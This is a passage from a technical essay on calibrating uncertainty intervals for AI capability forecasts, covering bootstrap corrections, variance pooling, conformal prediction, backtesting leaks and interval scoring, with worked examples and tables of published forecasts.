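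This formula raised coverage from 81% to 89% on the Canadian climate model's annual temperature forecasts. The model made ten forecasts every 1 January, and Siegert and colleagues removed a linear trend before fitting the correction. They tested it on the years 1991 to 2010 at many points on the globe, and both the log score and the CRPS improved at most of them. With two fitted coefficients and 25 independent training years, the plug-in method should have covered about 87%. It may have covered only 81% because many forecasts lay far from the training average, where the formula widens the interval most.

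For more complicated corrections, which have no such formula, Siegert and colleagues propose a predictive bootstrap. The forecaster draws $n$ past pairs of forecast and outcome at random, with replacement, and refits the correction. After many repetitions, the forecaster averages the resulting normal distributions with equal weights.

They applied the bootstrap to 20 winters of forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. This record is about as short as an AI forecaster's. They predicted each winter using four parameters fitted to the other 19. The bootstrap hardly changed the log score in most winters but improved it in the three whose outcomes fell far out in the tails. They consider 20 outcomes too few for a robust test. The winter of 2010 also had a large influence on the fit. Leaving it out reduced the correlation between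 the forecasts' disagreement and their error from 0.45 to 0.3.

On 8,879 daily temperature forecasts, the bootstrap improved the scores even when each fit used hundreds of days of data, though with a 50-day window it made the distributions slightly too wide. For three-month-ahead forecasts of European temperature, allowing for parameter uncertainty made no difference on average. It did not make forecasts worse on average in any case tested.

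With a very short record, the bootstrap can widen the forecast distribution too little. If the forecaster fits only a shift and a variance by maximum likelihood, the variance fitted to each resample averages $(n-1)/n$ times the original estimate. This reduction exactly offsets the variance added by differences in the fitted shifts. The averaged distribution therefore has heavier tails than the plug-in curve but the same total variance, which is still too small. The $t$ formula corrects this, so a forecaster should use it wherever it applies.

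The formula and the bootstrap both assume that past pairs are independent and that future pairs will follow the same relationship, so neither allows for a change in the trend. Siegert and colleagues suggest resampling blocks of consecutive pairs when errors are correlated over time, but a dozen outcomes contain very few separate blocks.

### Borrowing error sizes from other series

Averaging over the variance widens the interval because the forecaster's own record says so little about it. Related series can supply some of the missing information. Genetics has the same problem, since an experiment may measure thousands of genes in only a handful of samples. Phipson, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes*, describe and improve the standard solution. It treats the true variance of each series as a draw from a common distribution,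 centred near $s_0^2$. The best estimate for one series is then a weighted average,

$$\tilde s^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d\,s^2}{d_0 + d},$$

where $s^2$ is the series' own variance on $d$ degrees of freedom, and $d_0$ is the weight given to the other series. The forecast uses a $t$ distribution with $d_0 + d$ degrees of freedom.

The series with five growth rates has a variance of 0.205 on 4 degrees of freedom. Suppose related series suggest a variance of 0.5, and the forecaster gives them a weight of 8. Then

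$$\tilde s^2 = \frac{8 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.205}{12} = 0.402$$

on 12 degrees of freedom. For a forecast two steps ahead, the random-walk formula multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2.8}$. The 90% interval therefore extends

$$1.78 \times \sqrt{0.402} \times \sqrt{2.8} \approx 1.9 \text{ doublings}$$

either way. This is a factor of 3.7, compared with 3.1 from the series alone. The standard deviation rose by 40%, but the interval widened by only 17% on the logarithmic scale, because the multiplier from the $t$ distribution fell from 2.13 to 1.78.

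The next table varies the two borrowed numbers.

| Variance suggested by related series | Weight $d_0$ | Pooled variance | 90% interval, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 0 | 0.205 | 3.1 |
| 0.205 | 8 | 0.205 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.303 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.402 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.451 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 0.735 | 5.9 |

Borrowing a variance from related series can narrow an interval as well as widen it. With a weight of $d_0 = 8$, it narrows the interval whenever the borrowed variance is below about 0.34. Changing the weight has little effect here, but doubling the borrowed variance from 0.5 to 1.0 has a large one. The forecaster should therefore spend more effort on choosing the related series than on choosing $d_0$.

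Geneticists estimate $d_0$ from how much the variances differ between genes. If they differ by no more than chance would produce, $d_0$ is very large and every gene gets nearly the same variance estimate. If they differ widely, $d_0$ is small. People forecasting AI capabilities rarely have enough series to do this. With ten series of 4 degrees of freedom each, the logarithms of the estimated variances would have an expected variance of 0.64 if all the series were equally volatile, and 0.93 if $d_0$ were 8. The standard error of that variance is about 0.3 to 0.4, so a forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from ten series.

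A few very erratic series can also distort the estimate for all the others, because they make the variances look more different than most of them are. This lowers $d_0$ and reduces the borrowing for every series. Phipson and colleagues reset the most extreme variances to less extreme values before estimating $d_0$, by default the lowest 5% and the highest 10%. They then give each outlying gene a smaller $d_0$, so it relies more on its own data. In a simulation of 10,000 genes with 4 degrees of freedom each, including 250 very erratic ones, this method estimated the common distribution considerably more accurately than the standard one. With ten AI series, the highest 10% is a single series, so a forecaster can check how the result changes without it.

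### Which series are similar enough

The related series should have errors of about the same size, on the same scale and at the same forecast distance. Lafond and colleagues warn against combining raw errors from technologies that differ in volatility. They rescale the errors to check whether the formula and the shape of the distribution are right, but each technology still needs its own estimate of volatility.

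The technology data can also be used to estimate the volatility of a fast-moving series. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which the standard deviation of annual changes in log cost equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement. Phipson and colleagues allow for this kind of relationship by letting $s_0^2$ vary with a characteristic of the series. The series in the five-growth-rate example improves by 2.8 doublings a year. At that rate, the straight line gives a half-yearly variance of 2.3. Farmer and Lafond's second fit to the same data, a curve that is straight on logarithmic axes, gives 0.7. With a weight of 8, the 90% interval is a factor of 14 using the straight line and a factor of 4.5 using the curve.

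The gap is so large because the example improves more than twice as fast as any technology in the data. The series' own record helps to choose between the curves. If the common variance were 2.3, with a weight of 8, the chance of a series showing a variance as low as 0.205 would be less than 2%. With a common variance of 0.7, the chance would be about 13%.

Other AI benchmarks are closer in subject, but few share a unit with time horizons. Even two versions of METR's task suite differ in scale. Costa found a slope of 1.206 between them, which would make variances about 45% larger on the newer version. Errors on a capability index have to be converted into doublings of the time horizon. By Ho and colleagues' formula, 0.1 on their index corresponds to about half a doubling, and any error in the conversion affects every borrowed variance. A single benchmark also measures progress well only over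 a limited range of difficulty. As models approach the top score, its year-to-year changes shrink even if progress is no steadier.

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. Their method predicts a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. But the scores come from developers and outside testers who use different settings, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. Variances calculated from such a collection would include noise that METR's more uniform measurements lack.

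Similar levels don't guarantee similar volatility either. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines whether scores on economically relevant benchmarks follow from scores on others, and finds that structural and predictive tests disagree. Even when one score successfully predicts another, it doesn't directly show how irregularly either will grow.

Moving together also reduces what the extra series contribute. If $G$ series each have $d$ degrees of freedom, and their shocks have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average variance is about as reliable as one with

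$$\frac{G\,d}{1+(G-1)\rho^2}$$

degrees of freedom. Ten independent series with 4 degrees of freedom each would provide 40. With a correlation of 0.8, they provide about 6. They also all cover the same few years, so if progress happened to be unusually steady in that period, every variance will be too low.

The best sources for a borrowed variance are time horizons for other kinds of work, measured on separate tasks and forecast by the same method and equally far ahead. Their errors are already in doublings, so they need no conversion. Industrial technologies are less similar, but their records cover decades, including periods when a trend changed, so they are useful for checking whether a borrowed variance is too small.

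### Conformal intervals

All the previous remedies assume a shape for the distribution. Conformal prediction takes the width of the interval from a rank among past errors instead. The forecaster sorts $n$ past errors by size, ignoring their sign. For an interval with stated probability $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the error in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) gives this rule and its guarantee. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the interval contains the next outcome with at least the stated probability. The reason is that the next error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is no larger than the $k$-th past error with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. The past errors must come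 from forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes, because training errors are too small.

For a 90% interval with eight errors, the rule would need the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 past errors, and a 95% interval at least 19. With 9 to 18 errors, the 90% interval extends as far as the largest one, so a single outcome determines its width. In the ten-error example, the largest error is 5 doublings, so the interval extends a factor of 32 in either direction. The other nine errors alone would give ±1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5. An 80% interval is much more stable, since even with all ten errors it uses the ninth smallest, which is 1.3 doublings.

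The guarantee is also an average over many possible records. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) states that, when errors are independent, the true coverage across records follows an exact beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With nine errors, the mean is 90%, but one record in ten gives coverage below 77%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows the same variation in simulations and proposes a stricter choice of rank. A forecaster who wants to be 90% sure that the true coverage is at least 90% needs 22 errors, even when using the largest. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that testing the interval on a limited number of new outcomes adds further random variation to the measured coverage.

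AI forecasts are rarely exchangeable. For example, suppose one-year errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, and the forecaster sets the interval's half-width to the largest absolute error from twelve past forecasts. The interval then typically covers about 94% of outcomes. If the doubling time shortens from 196 to 131 days and the forecaster keeps the old rate, new one-year forecasts are too low by an average of 0.92 doublings, and coverage falls to about 78%.

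Overlapping forecasts are a problem even without a trend break, but collecting nine one-year forecasts that do not overlap takes nine years from one series. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a result that dependence can reduce coverage by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/n}$, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly how many steps it takes for observations to become nearly independent. For twelve quarterly forecasts that stay correlated for a year, this is $\sqrt{4/12}$, or about 0.58, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Dependence also changes how much the observed coverage varies by chance around the stated probability. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive that variation and find that very strong dependence can make it non-normal.

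Several methods relax the assumption. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to errors that are likely to resemble the next one, such as recent ones, but this leaves fewer effective errors in a record that is already short. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error rate after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.10 and $\gamma$ of 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate to 0.055. The next interval then needs at least 18 past errors to have a finite width, and it takes nine hits to return to the original rate. With one outcome a year, that is nine years.

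### Two tests on AI systems

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, tested conformal intervals on 50 AI agents whose scores are updated hourly. Benchmarks make up 35% of each score, and the rest comes from adoption (such as downloads), public sentiment, and how actively developers maintain the agent's software. Gao et al. trained the forecast on the first 70% of the scoring history and used the remaining 30% to set the interval widths. The table compares their 80% conformal intervals with intervals from a formula that assumes normally distributed errors.

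| Hours ahead | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Normal-formula coverage | Normal-formula width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.016 | 94% | 0.021 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.044 | 89% | 0.051 |
| 24 | 81% | 0.098 | 83% | 0.103 |
| 48 | 80% | 0.152 | 80% | 0.145 |
| 72 | 79% | 0.195 | 78% | 0.178 |

Conformal coverage stayed within three percentage points of the target at every forecast horizon. The normal formula gave intervals that were much too wide for the first few hours, but it did about as well as the conformal method from 24 hours on.

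Agents differed widely around these averages. The 15 whose sentiment scores varied most between platforms had an average coverage of only 64.6%. When Gao and colleagues calibrated these volatile agents separately, their coverage rose to 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider. The size of the original shortfall is uncertain. The paper also reports average coverage of 80.4% for all 50 agents before this change, but with the other 35 at about 80%, the overall average should have been about 75%. Still, the rise in coverage supports the advice to borrow errors only from series of similar volatility.

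Yearly frontier forecasts differ from this test in almost every important way. The test's scores tend to return to an average, which the forecasting method relies on, whereas time horizons keep growing. The test scored forecasts hourly, so it quickly collected many forecast errors, and its longest forecast was for three days. A new release is the event most like frontier progress, and the paper acknowledges that it violates exchangeability. After one such release, ordinary conformal intervals kept their old width and lost coverage. The adaptive version widened by 35% within six hours and settled down over 48 hours, but only because new outcomes arrived every hour.

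Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used conformal intervals to predict when induction would appear during training. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random seeds, which set the random choices in each run. In each run, a simpler internal mechanism formed first, typically 975 training steps before induction appeared. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval around that delay, with a stated 90% probability of containing the outcome. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the outcome in all 15 remaining runs.

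All 15 held-out runs fell inside the interval, which is a good result but weak evidence about coverage. With 15 calibration errors, the 90% rule uses the largest one to set the interval's width. If the 30 seeds are exchangeable, there is a 50% chance that the largest of the 30 errors belongs to a calibration run, in which case all 15 held-out runs fall inside the interval. Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true coverage as low as 82%.

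Howe then fixed the interval in advance and tested it on new kinds of runs. It covered all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training data, and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, multiplied the delay by 2.27, and halving the amount of data per step multiplied it by 2.35. The resulting delays of about 2,200 steps were far outside the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, under which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the earlier mechanism forms. An interval based on this rule covered all five runs at another new learning rate.

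Training runs that differ only in their random seed are close to exchangeable by design, but successive frontier models are not. Developers change the size, data and training method each time, and Howe's first interval failed under changes of this kind. Howe says the study does not establish that the method works for frontier models, because laboratories have only one run of each and most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The study also forecasts when a capability will appear in a training run already under way, whereas a forecast of next year's longest time horizon concerns models that developers may not have started training.

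## Testing intervals when few forecasts have resolved

Howe could check an interval by training more models, but nobody can do that with frontier systems. Waiting for forecasts to resolve gives a forecaster only one separate outcome a year. To learn faster, the forecaster has to test the method on past dates or use more information from each outcome than whether it fell inside the interval.

### Running a backtest

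A backtest applies a forecasting method to past dates and compares the forecasts with what followed. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts on 53 technologies were backtests. For time horizons, the steps are:

1. Write down the whole method and freeze it, including the data series, the training window, the formula for the spread and the distances to forecast.
2. Start at the earliest date with enough data. Lafond and colleagues required five growth rates and at least one later year to forecast.
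3. Fit the method using only figures published by that date, and issue a distribution for each distance.
4. Record each error, the percentile at which the outcome landed, and whether the interval contained it.
5. Move the date forward, perhaps by a quarter, and repeat without changing the method.
6. Report the results separately for each distance.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommends evaluating each forecast horizon separately because scores for distant forecasts vary more and can dominate an average. Pooling horizons can also make intervals look well calibrated when they are too wide at three months and too narrow at two years.

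For step 3, the relevant date is when METR published a figure, because METR sometimes measures a model long after its release and skips some releases entirely. METR released its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, and according to Fithian, the last model it added to the series was Claude Mythos in May 2026. One-year forecasts issued at the end of March, June and September 2025 have resolved, but the June and September forecasts share an outcome because the record did not change between those months in 2026. A longer backtest has to use measurements of older models that nobody had at the time, so it can test a formula for the spread but can't show how well a real forecaster would have done.

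Few AI forecasters have published a test of this kind. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran a backtest that scored central forecasts but not intervals. Costa has called for frozen backtests.

### How later knowledge gets in

Revised scores are the easiest leak to overlook in a backtest. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Suppose a backtest set in August 2025 draws a line through these two models. The figures available then give a doubling time of 6.2 months and a one-year forecast of about 9 hours, while the revised figures give 4.9 months and about 20 hours. The two forecasts differ by 1.2 doublings, more than the standard deviation of Cotra's forecast. A forecaster predicting METR's published figure should count such revisions as part of the forecast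 error, because they would have affected a real forecast too.

The choice of benchmarks can leak information as well. People tend to remember the benchmarks on which models made steady, visible progress, and a backtest on those will make progress look more predictable than it was. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in questions generated from news reports. The news rarely mentions a company after it shuts down, so few of the generated questions are about its later revenue, even though that would have been a reasonable question before the shutdown. The remedy is to list the benchmarks that existed at the start date and follow all of them, including any that stalled or that people stopped using.

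When forecasts are of dates, the resolved questions also over-represent fast progress. For example, a question about when a model will first score 90% on some test has an outcome only once a model has reached that score. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered just from the fact that they had resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can do this by predicting the score that models will have reached on a fixed date.

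The forecaster can also leak the outcomes by choosing the method after seeing them. Suppose someone tries five ways of setting the spread on ten past outcomes, and the 90% intervals from each truly cover only 75%. Each method has a 24% chance of covering at least nine of the ten outcomes. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the five did so would be 75%. Methods scored on the same outcomes tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers that chance, but the best record of the five still overstates the method's true coverage. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published critique of AI timelines, points out that forecasters rarely say how many versions they tried. Saks also predicted that correcting one well-known forecast for this search would widen its interval by a factor of at least 2.3, then calculated a factor of 1.285 and reported that the prediction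 had failed.

Later knowledge leaks into language models' backdated forecasts through their training data and search tools. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found pervasive leakage. It recommends searching a frozen, time-stamped copy of the web instead. Paleka and colleagues say a developer's stated knowledge cutoff is unreliable and a model's release date is the safer limit.

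*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a leaked probability as a mixture of the honest forecast and the answer:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $w$ measures how much of the answer leaked. The error shrinks by a factor of $1-w$, so the Brier score shrinks by $(1-w)^2$. Even a $w$ of 0.3 halves it. The improvement is large only where the honest forecast was badly wrong, which means that leakage mostly hides surprises. That is especially harmful in a test of 90% intervals, because the surprises are the misses that the test needs to count.

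### What ten outcomes can show

Suppose a backtest with none of these leaks yields ten independent outcomes, and seven fall inside their 90% intervals. The probability of seven or fewer hits under perfect calibration is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.07.$$

A test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time therefore can't reject at seven hits. It can reject only at six or fewer, a result that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 1.3% of the time. The table shows how often this test would reject forecasters whose intervals are too narrow.

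| True coverage of the "90%" intervals | Chance of six or fewer hits in ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 83% |

When only ten forecasts have resolved, 90% intervals that actually cover 70% of outcomes still pass a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level about two times in three. Detecting this shortfall 80% of the time takes 25 independent outcomes, and detecting a true coverage of 80% equally often takes nearly 80. Even if all ten outcomes fall inside their intervals, the exact 95% confidence interval for true coverage extends down to 69%.

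Scores other than coverage also depend heavily on luck in small samples. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, analysed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. Its users' combined forecasts on these questions had an average Brier score of 0.207. A simulation that treated the forecasts as perfectly calibrated and the questions as independent produced a worse score nearly a quarter of the time.

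The size of each error carries more information than a count of hits. One test divides each error by its stated standard deviation and adds up the squares. If the errors are normal and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the sum for ten forecasts exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. If the forecaster's 90% intervals really cover 70% of outcomes, the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.59, and the sum exceeds 18.3 about 70% of the time. The test is therefore twice as likely to catch this problem as counting hits. However, heavy tails can push the sum above 18.3 even when the intervals do cover 90% of outcomes.

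### When outcomes move together

Resolved AI forecasts are seldom independent. Ten one-year forecasts issued three months apart cover only about three separate years of progress. Forecasts for ten benchmarks over the same year are also dependent, because one unusually strong generation of models can beat the trend on all of them.

Suppose the errors on ten benchmarks are normal and have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A forecaster with calibrated 90% intervals then gets six or fewer hits about 7% of the time, compared with 1.3% if the errors were independent. Keeping false alarms below 5% means lowering the test's threshold to five or fewer hits, which reduces its chance of detecting a forecaster with 70% coverage from 35% to about 22%.

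A reckless forecaster can also look skilled when many questions depend on the same outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 forecasting many questions about American politics in 2025. This person picks one winner of the presidential election and makes every forecast depend on that choice. That gives them an even chance of an excellent score on all the questions, and so a better chance of topping the ranking than a calibrated forecaster has. Someone who assumes a three-month doubling time on every AI benchmark is making a similar bet, and if it succeeds, ten good results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

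Simulation can account for dependence, as it did in the hindcasts on technology costs. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can draw many sets of outcomes from the published distributions, keeping the real start dates and overlaps and adding a shock shared by all benchmarks. The share of simulated records with no more hits than the real one estimates the probability of such a record if the intervals are calibrated. With so few outcomes, the forecaster has to assume a size for the shared shock, so it helps to try several.

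### The interval score

Ranking forecasters by coverage alone would reward vague intervals, since an interval from one minute to a thousand years will contain almost any time horizon. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, Bracher and colleagues give it as

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

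Lower is better. For a 90% interval $\alpha$ is 0.1, so every doubling by which the outcome misses the interval costs 20 points.

Suppose three forecasters each issue ten forecasts with the same medians, and the absolute errors of those medians are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 doublings.

| 90% interval, in doublings | Hits | Width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
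| Narrow: ±0.8 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Wide: ±1.6 | 10 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Vague: ±5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The narrow forecaster misses by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 doublings, a total of 1.1, which adds a penalty of 22 points, or 2.2 per forecast. The wide forecaster does better, and the vague one does far worse despite having the same perfect coverage as the wide one. The ranking of the narrow and wide forecasters is fragile, because they would have tied if the largest error had been 1.2 doublings instead of 1.5.

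The score encourages honest intervals by balancing a penalty for width against a penalty for misses. Moving both ends of a 90% interval outwards by 0.1 doublings adds 0.2 to the score of every forecast and subtracts 2 for each miss larger than 0.1 doublings. Widening therefore improves the average score as long as more than one outcome in ten falls outside the interval.

Coverage and the interval score can rank methods differently on real forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compared two methods that forecast American flu activity a week ahead during the 2016–17 season. The first method's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and the second's contained all of them. The first method did better on coverage because 88% is closer to 80%. But the intervals were about equally wide, and the second method avoided the penalties for outcomes outside the interval, so it had the better interval score.

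Counting hits also treats the outcome as exact, but the alternative curves in METR's March note can shift a horizon by about 0.6 doublings, enough to turn a hit into a miss. The interval score changes gradually as the outcome crosses the edge of the interval, but the penalty rises steeply beyond it, so the forecaster should still state in advance which task suite and published figure will settle the forecast.

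### Choosing a score

The interval score suits forecasts published as a single range, the form in which many AI forecasts appear. It ignores where in the interval the outcome fell. If the forecaster also gives a median and further intervals, the weighted interval score uses all of them:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right),$$

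where $m$ is the median and $K$ the number of intervals. With many evenly spaced intervals it approaches the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in that field. Forecasters there usually publish 11 intervals and a median.

The weighted interval score can approximate the CRPS well even with only three quantiles. For Cotra's median of 24 hours and 60% range of 15 to 40 hours, the weighted interval score is 0.19 if the outcome is 24 hours and 0.43 if it is 40. The CRPS of the normal curve fitted to the same percentiles is 0.20 and 0.44. At 60 hours the two scores differ more, at 1.02 and 0.89, because a single 60% interval contains little information about the tails. Adding a 90% interval makes the tails easier to score.

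The CRPS is the natural choice when the whole distribution is available and a near miss is better than a distant one. Bracher and colleagues show how such scores differ from the log score by comparing two forecasts of a count, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If the outcome is 190, the first forecast gets the better log score because its heavier tail gave 190 a higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles were closer to 190, and it would have been slightly more useful to someone preparing hospital beds.

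Bracher and colleagues suggest the log score when a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences. But the log score requires a full probability density, so if the outcome falls outside the widest published interval, the scorer has to guess the shape of the tail. Those outcomes have the most influence on the average score. For AI forecasts published as a few percentiles, the weighted interval score, computed on a scale of doublings, is usually the practical choice.

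### Getting more from each outcome

Scoring several quantiles helps because when a forecaster's 90% interval is too narrow, the 50% interval usually is too, and outcomes fall outside the 50% interval more often. With ten outcomes, a calibrated forecaster expects five outside the 50% interval and one outside the 90% interval. The weighted interval score also splits into width, a penalty for forecasting too high and a penalty for forecasting too low, so it can be used to tell a biased median from a poor spread.

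Pooling standardised errors across benchmarks provides more outcomes for testing intervals. Dividing each error by the standard deviation its forecast stated makes a miss of one doubling on time horizons comparable with a miss of 0.4 on the logit of a test score. Before pooling errors in a similar way, Lafond and colleagues removed series that closely resembled others and very long series that would have supplied a disproportionate share of the errors. An AI forecaster can likewise keep one of several similar coding benchmarks and limit how many outcomes each benchmark contributes. Intervals that are too wide on one benchmark can still hide intervals that are too narrow on another, and recomputing the result with each benchmark left out in turn helps reveal this.

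A score means little without a baseline, because some quantities are easier to forecast than others. On 88 resolved questions about AI with numerical answers, Metaculus reported a CRPS of 0.096 for its users' combined forecasts, compared with 0.172 for a baseline that spread probability evenly over each question's allowed range. The forecasts therefore contained information, but this baseline is easy to beat because it ignores all past data. *EpiFlow* used a standard time-series model as its baseline. For time horizons, a fair baseline is the random walk with drift, with its spread calculated from the last five growth rates. If an elaborate method can't beat this baseline on the same outcomes, its extra parameters are not yet justified.

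Both methods should forecast the same outcomes, so that a surprise that worsens both scores partly cancels in the difference. It is harder to judge whether the remaining difference is due to luck. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test, the Diebold–Mariano test, has no widely accepted extension for dependence between forecasts of several series, and that forecasting several distances ahead at once creates a similar problem. Simulation with shared shocks is again the safer approach.

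### Keeping tuning and testing apart

A forecaster who widens intervals until they contain nine of ten past outcomes has not shown that the new intervals are calibrated, because those outcomes determined the width. A fair test needs outcomes that the forecaster did not use to set the width.

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) gives a strict example from electricity forecasting. The study registered its comparison in advance and began its final test on 16 October 2026, the day after one of the models was released, so that model could not have been trained on the test data. The study also excluded January to June 2026 because an earlier version of the baselines had already used those months as a final test. These restrictions limited the test to 18 days. Each method made 126 four-day forecasts, from 14 start dates in each of nine Nordic zones,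 but 18 days contain only four or five separate four-day periods.

With only ten resolved AI outcomes, it is better to go through them in chronological order than to split them into five for tuning and five for testing, which would leave too few for either. The forecaster sets the spread for each forecast using only outcomes that had resolved before that forecast was issued, scores the result, and then adds the new outcome to the tuning data. Every outcome after the first few then serves as a test before it affects the spread. This works only if the forecaster fixes the rule for updating the spread at the start, because changing it after a bad result turns the earlier tests into tuning data.

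### How large an adjustment ten outcomes justify

Suppose ten standardised errors have a mean square of 2.25, so that the actual errors were 1.5 times as large as stated. Taken at face value, this means widening every interval by 50%. But even with independent normal errors, the 95% confidence interval for the correct factor runs from 1.05 to 2.6. The forecaster can combine the record with the original spread in the same way as when borrowing a variance from related series:

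$$f^2 = \frac{d_0 + n\,\overline{z^2}}{d_0 + n},$$

where $f$ is the factor by which to multiply the stated standard deviation, $\overline{z^2}$ is the mean squared standardised error, $n$ is the number of independent outcomes and $d_0$ is the weight on the original spread. A $d_0$ of 10 suits a forecaster who thought beforehand that the stated standard deviation was probably within about 22% of the right value. In the example, $f$ is then 1.27.

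Ten errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information about a variance as three independent errors. The table shows the adjustment in both cases with $d_0 = 10$.

| Mean squared standardised error | Factor at face value | Ten independent outcomes | Ten outcomes with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
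| 4 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

A forecaster who was less confident in the original spread should adjust it more. With $d_0 = 3$, the factor for ten independent outcomes with a mean square of 2.25 is 1.40.

Counting hits leads to a similar adjustment. If seven of ten outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, the record suggests a true coverage of 70%, and the intervals would need to be 59% wider. Giving the stated 90% the weight of ten earlier outcomes raises the estimated coverage to 80%, which reduces the widening to 28%. So ten independent outcomes typically justify about half the correction they suggest at face value, and ten outcomes affected by the same surprise justify a quarter to a third of it. Forecasters should be slower to narrow intervals than to widen them, because short records often contain no large miss.

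## How published intervals for AI progress have performed

Few published forecasts of AI progress gave a range and have reached their target dates. Most of these concern 2025 or 2026 and many use the same benchmarks, so they provide only a few independent outcomes. But they cover several methods, which helps show whether forecasters put their ranges in the wrong place or made them too narrow.

The largest group of intervals comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 and that Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed. The 421 respondents forecast end-of-year values for five benchmarks and several other measures, and some added 80% ranges. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues fitted trends and gave 95% ranges for the dates when AI agents would reach certain scores. Cotra gave a range for the time horizon at the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't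 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a set of personal forecasts alongside those of experts, superforecasters and company leaders. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared new evidence with the AI Futures Project model's predictions from less than three months earlier.

| Date and method | Quantity | Median | Range | Outcome | Did the range hold? |
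|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 80%, one per person | 1.13 | 87% of ranges did |
| Early 2025, survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80%, one per person | 80.9% | 87% did |
| Early 2025, survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 80%, one per person | 82% | 70% did |
| Early 2025, survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 80%, one per person | 72.6% | 86% did |
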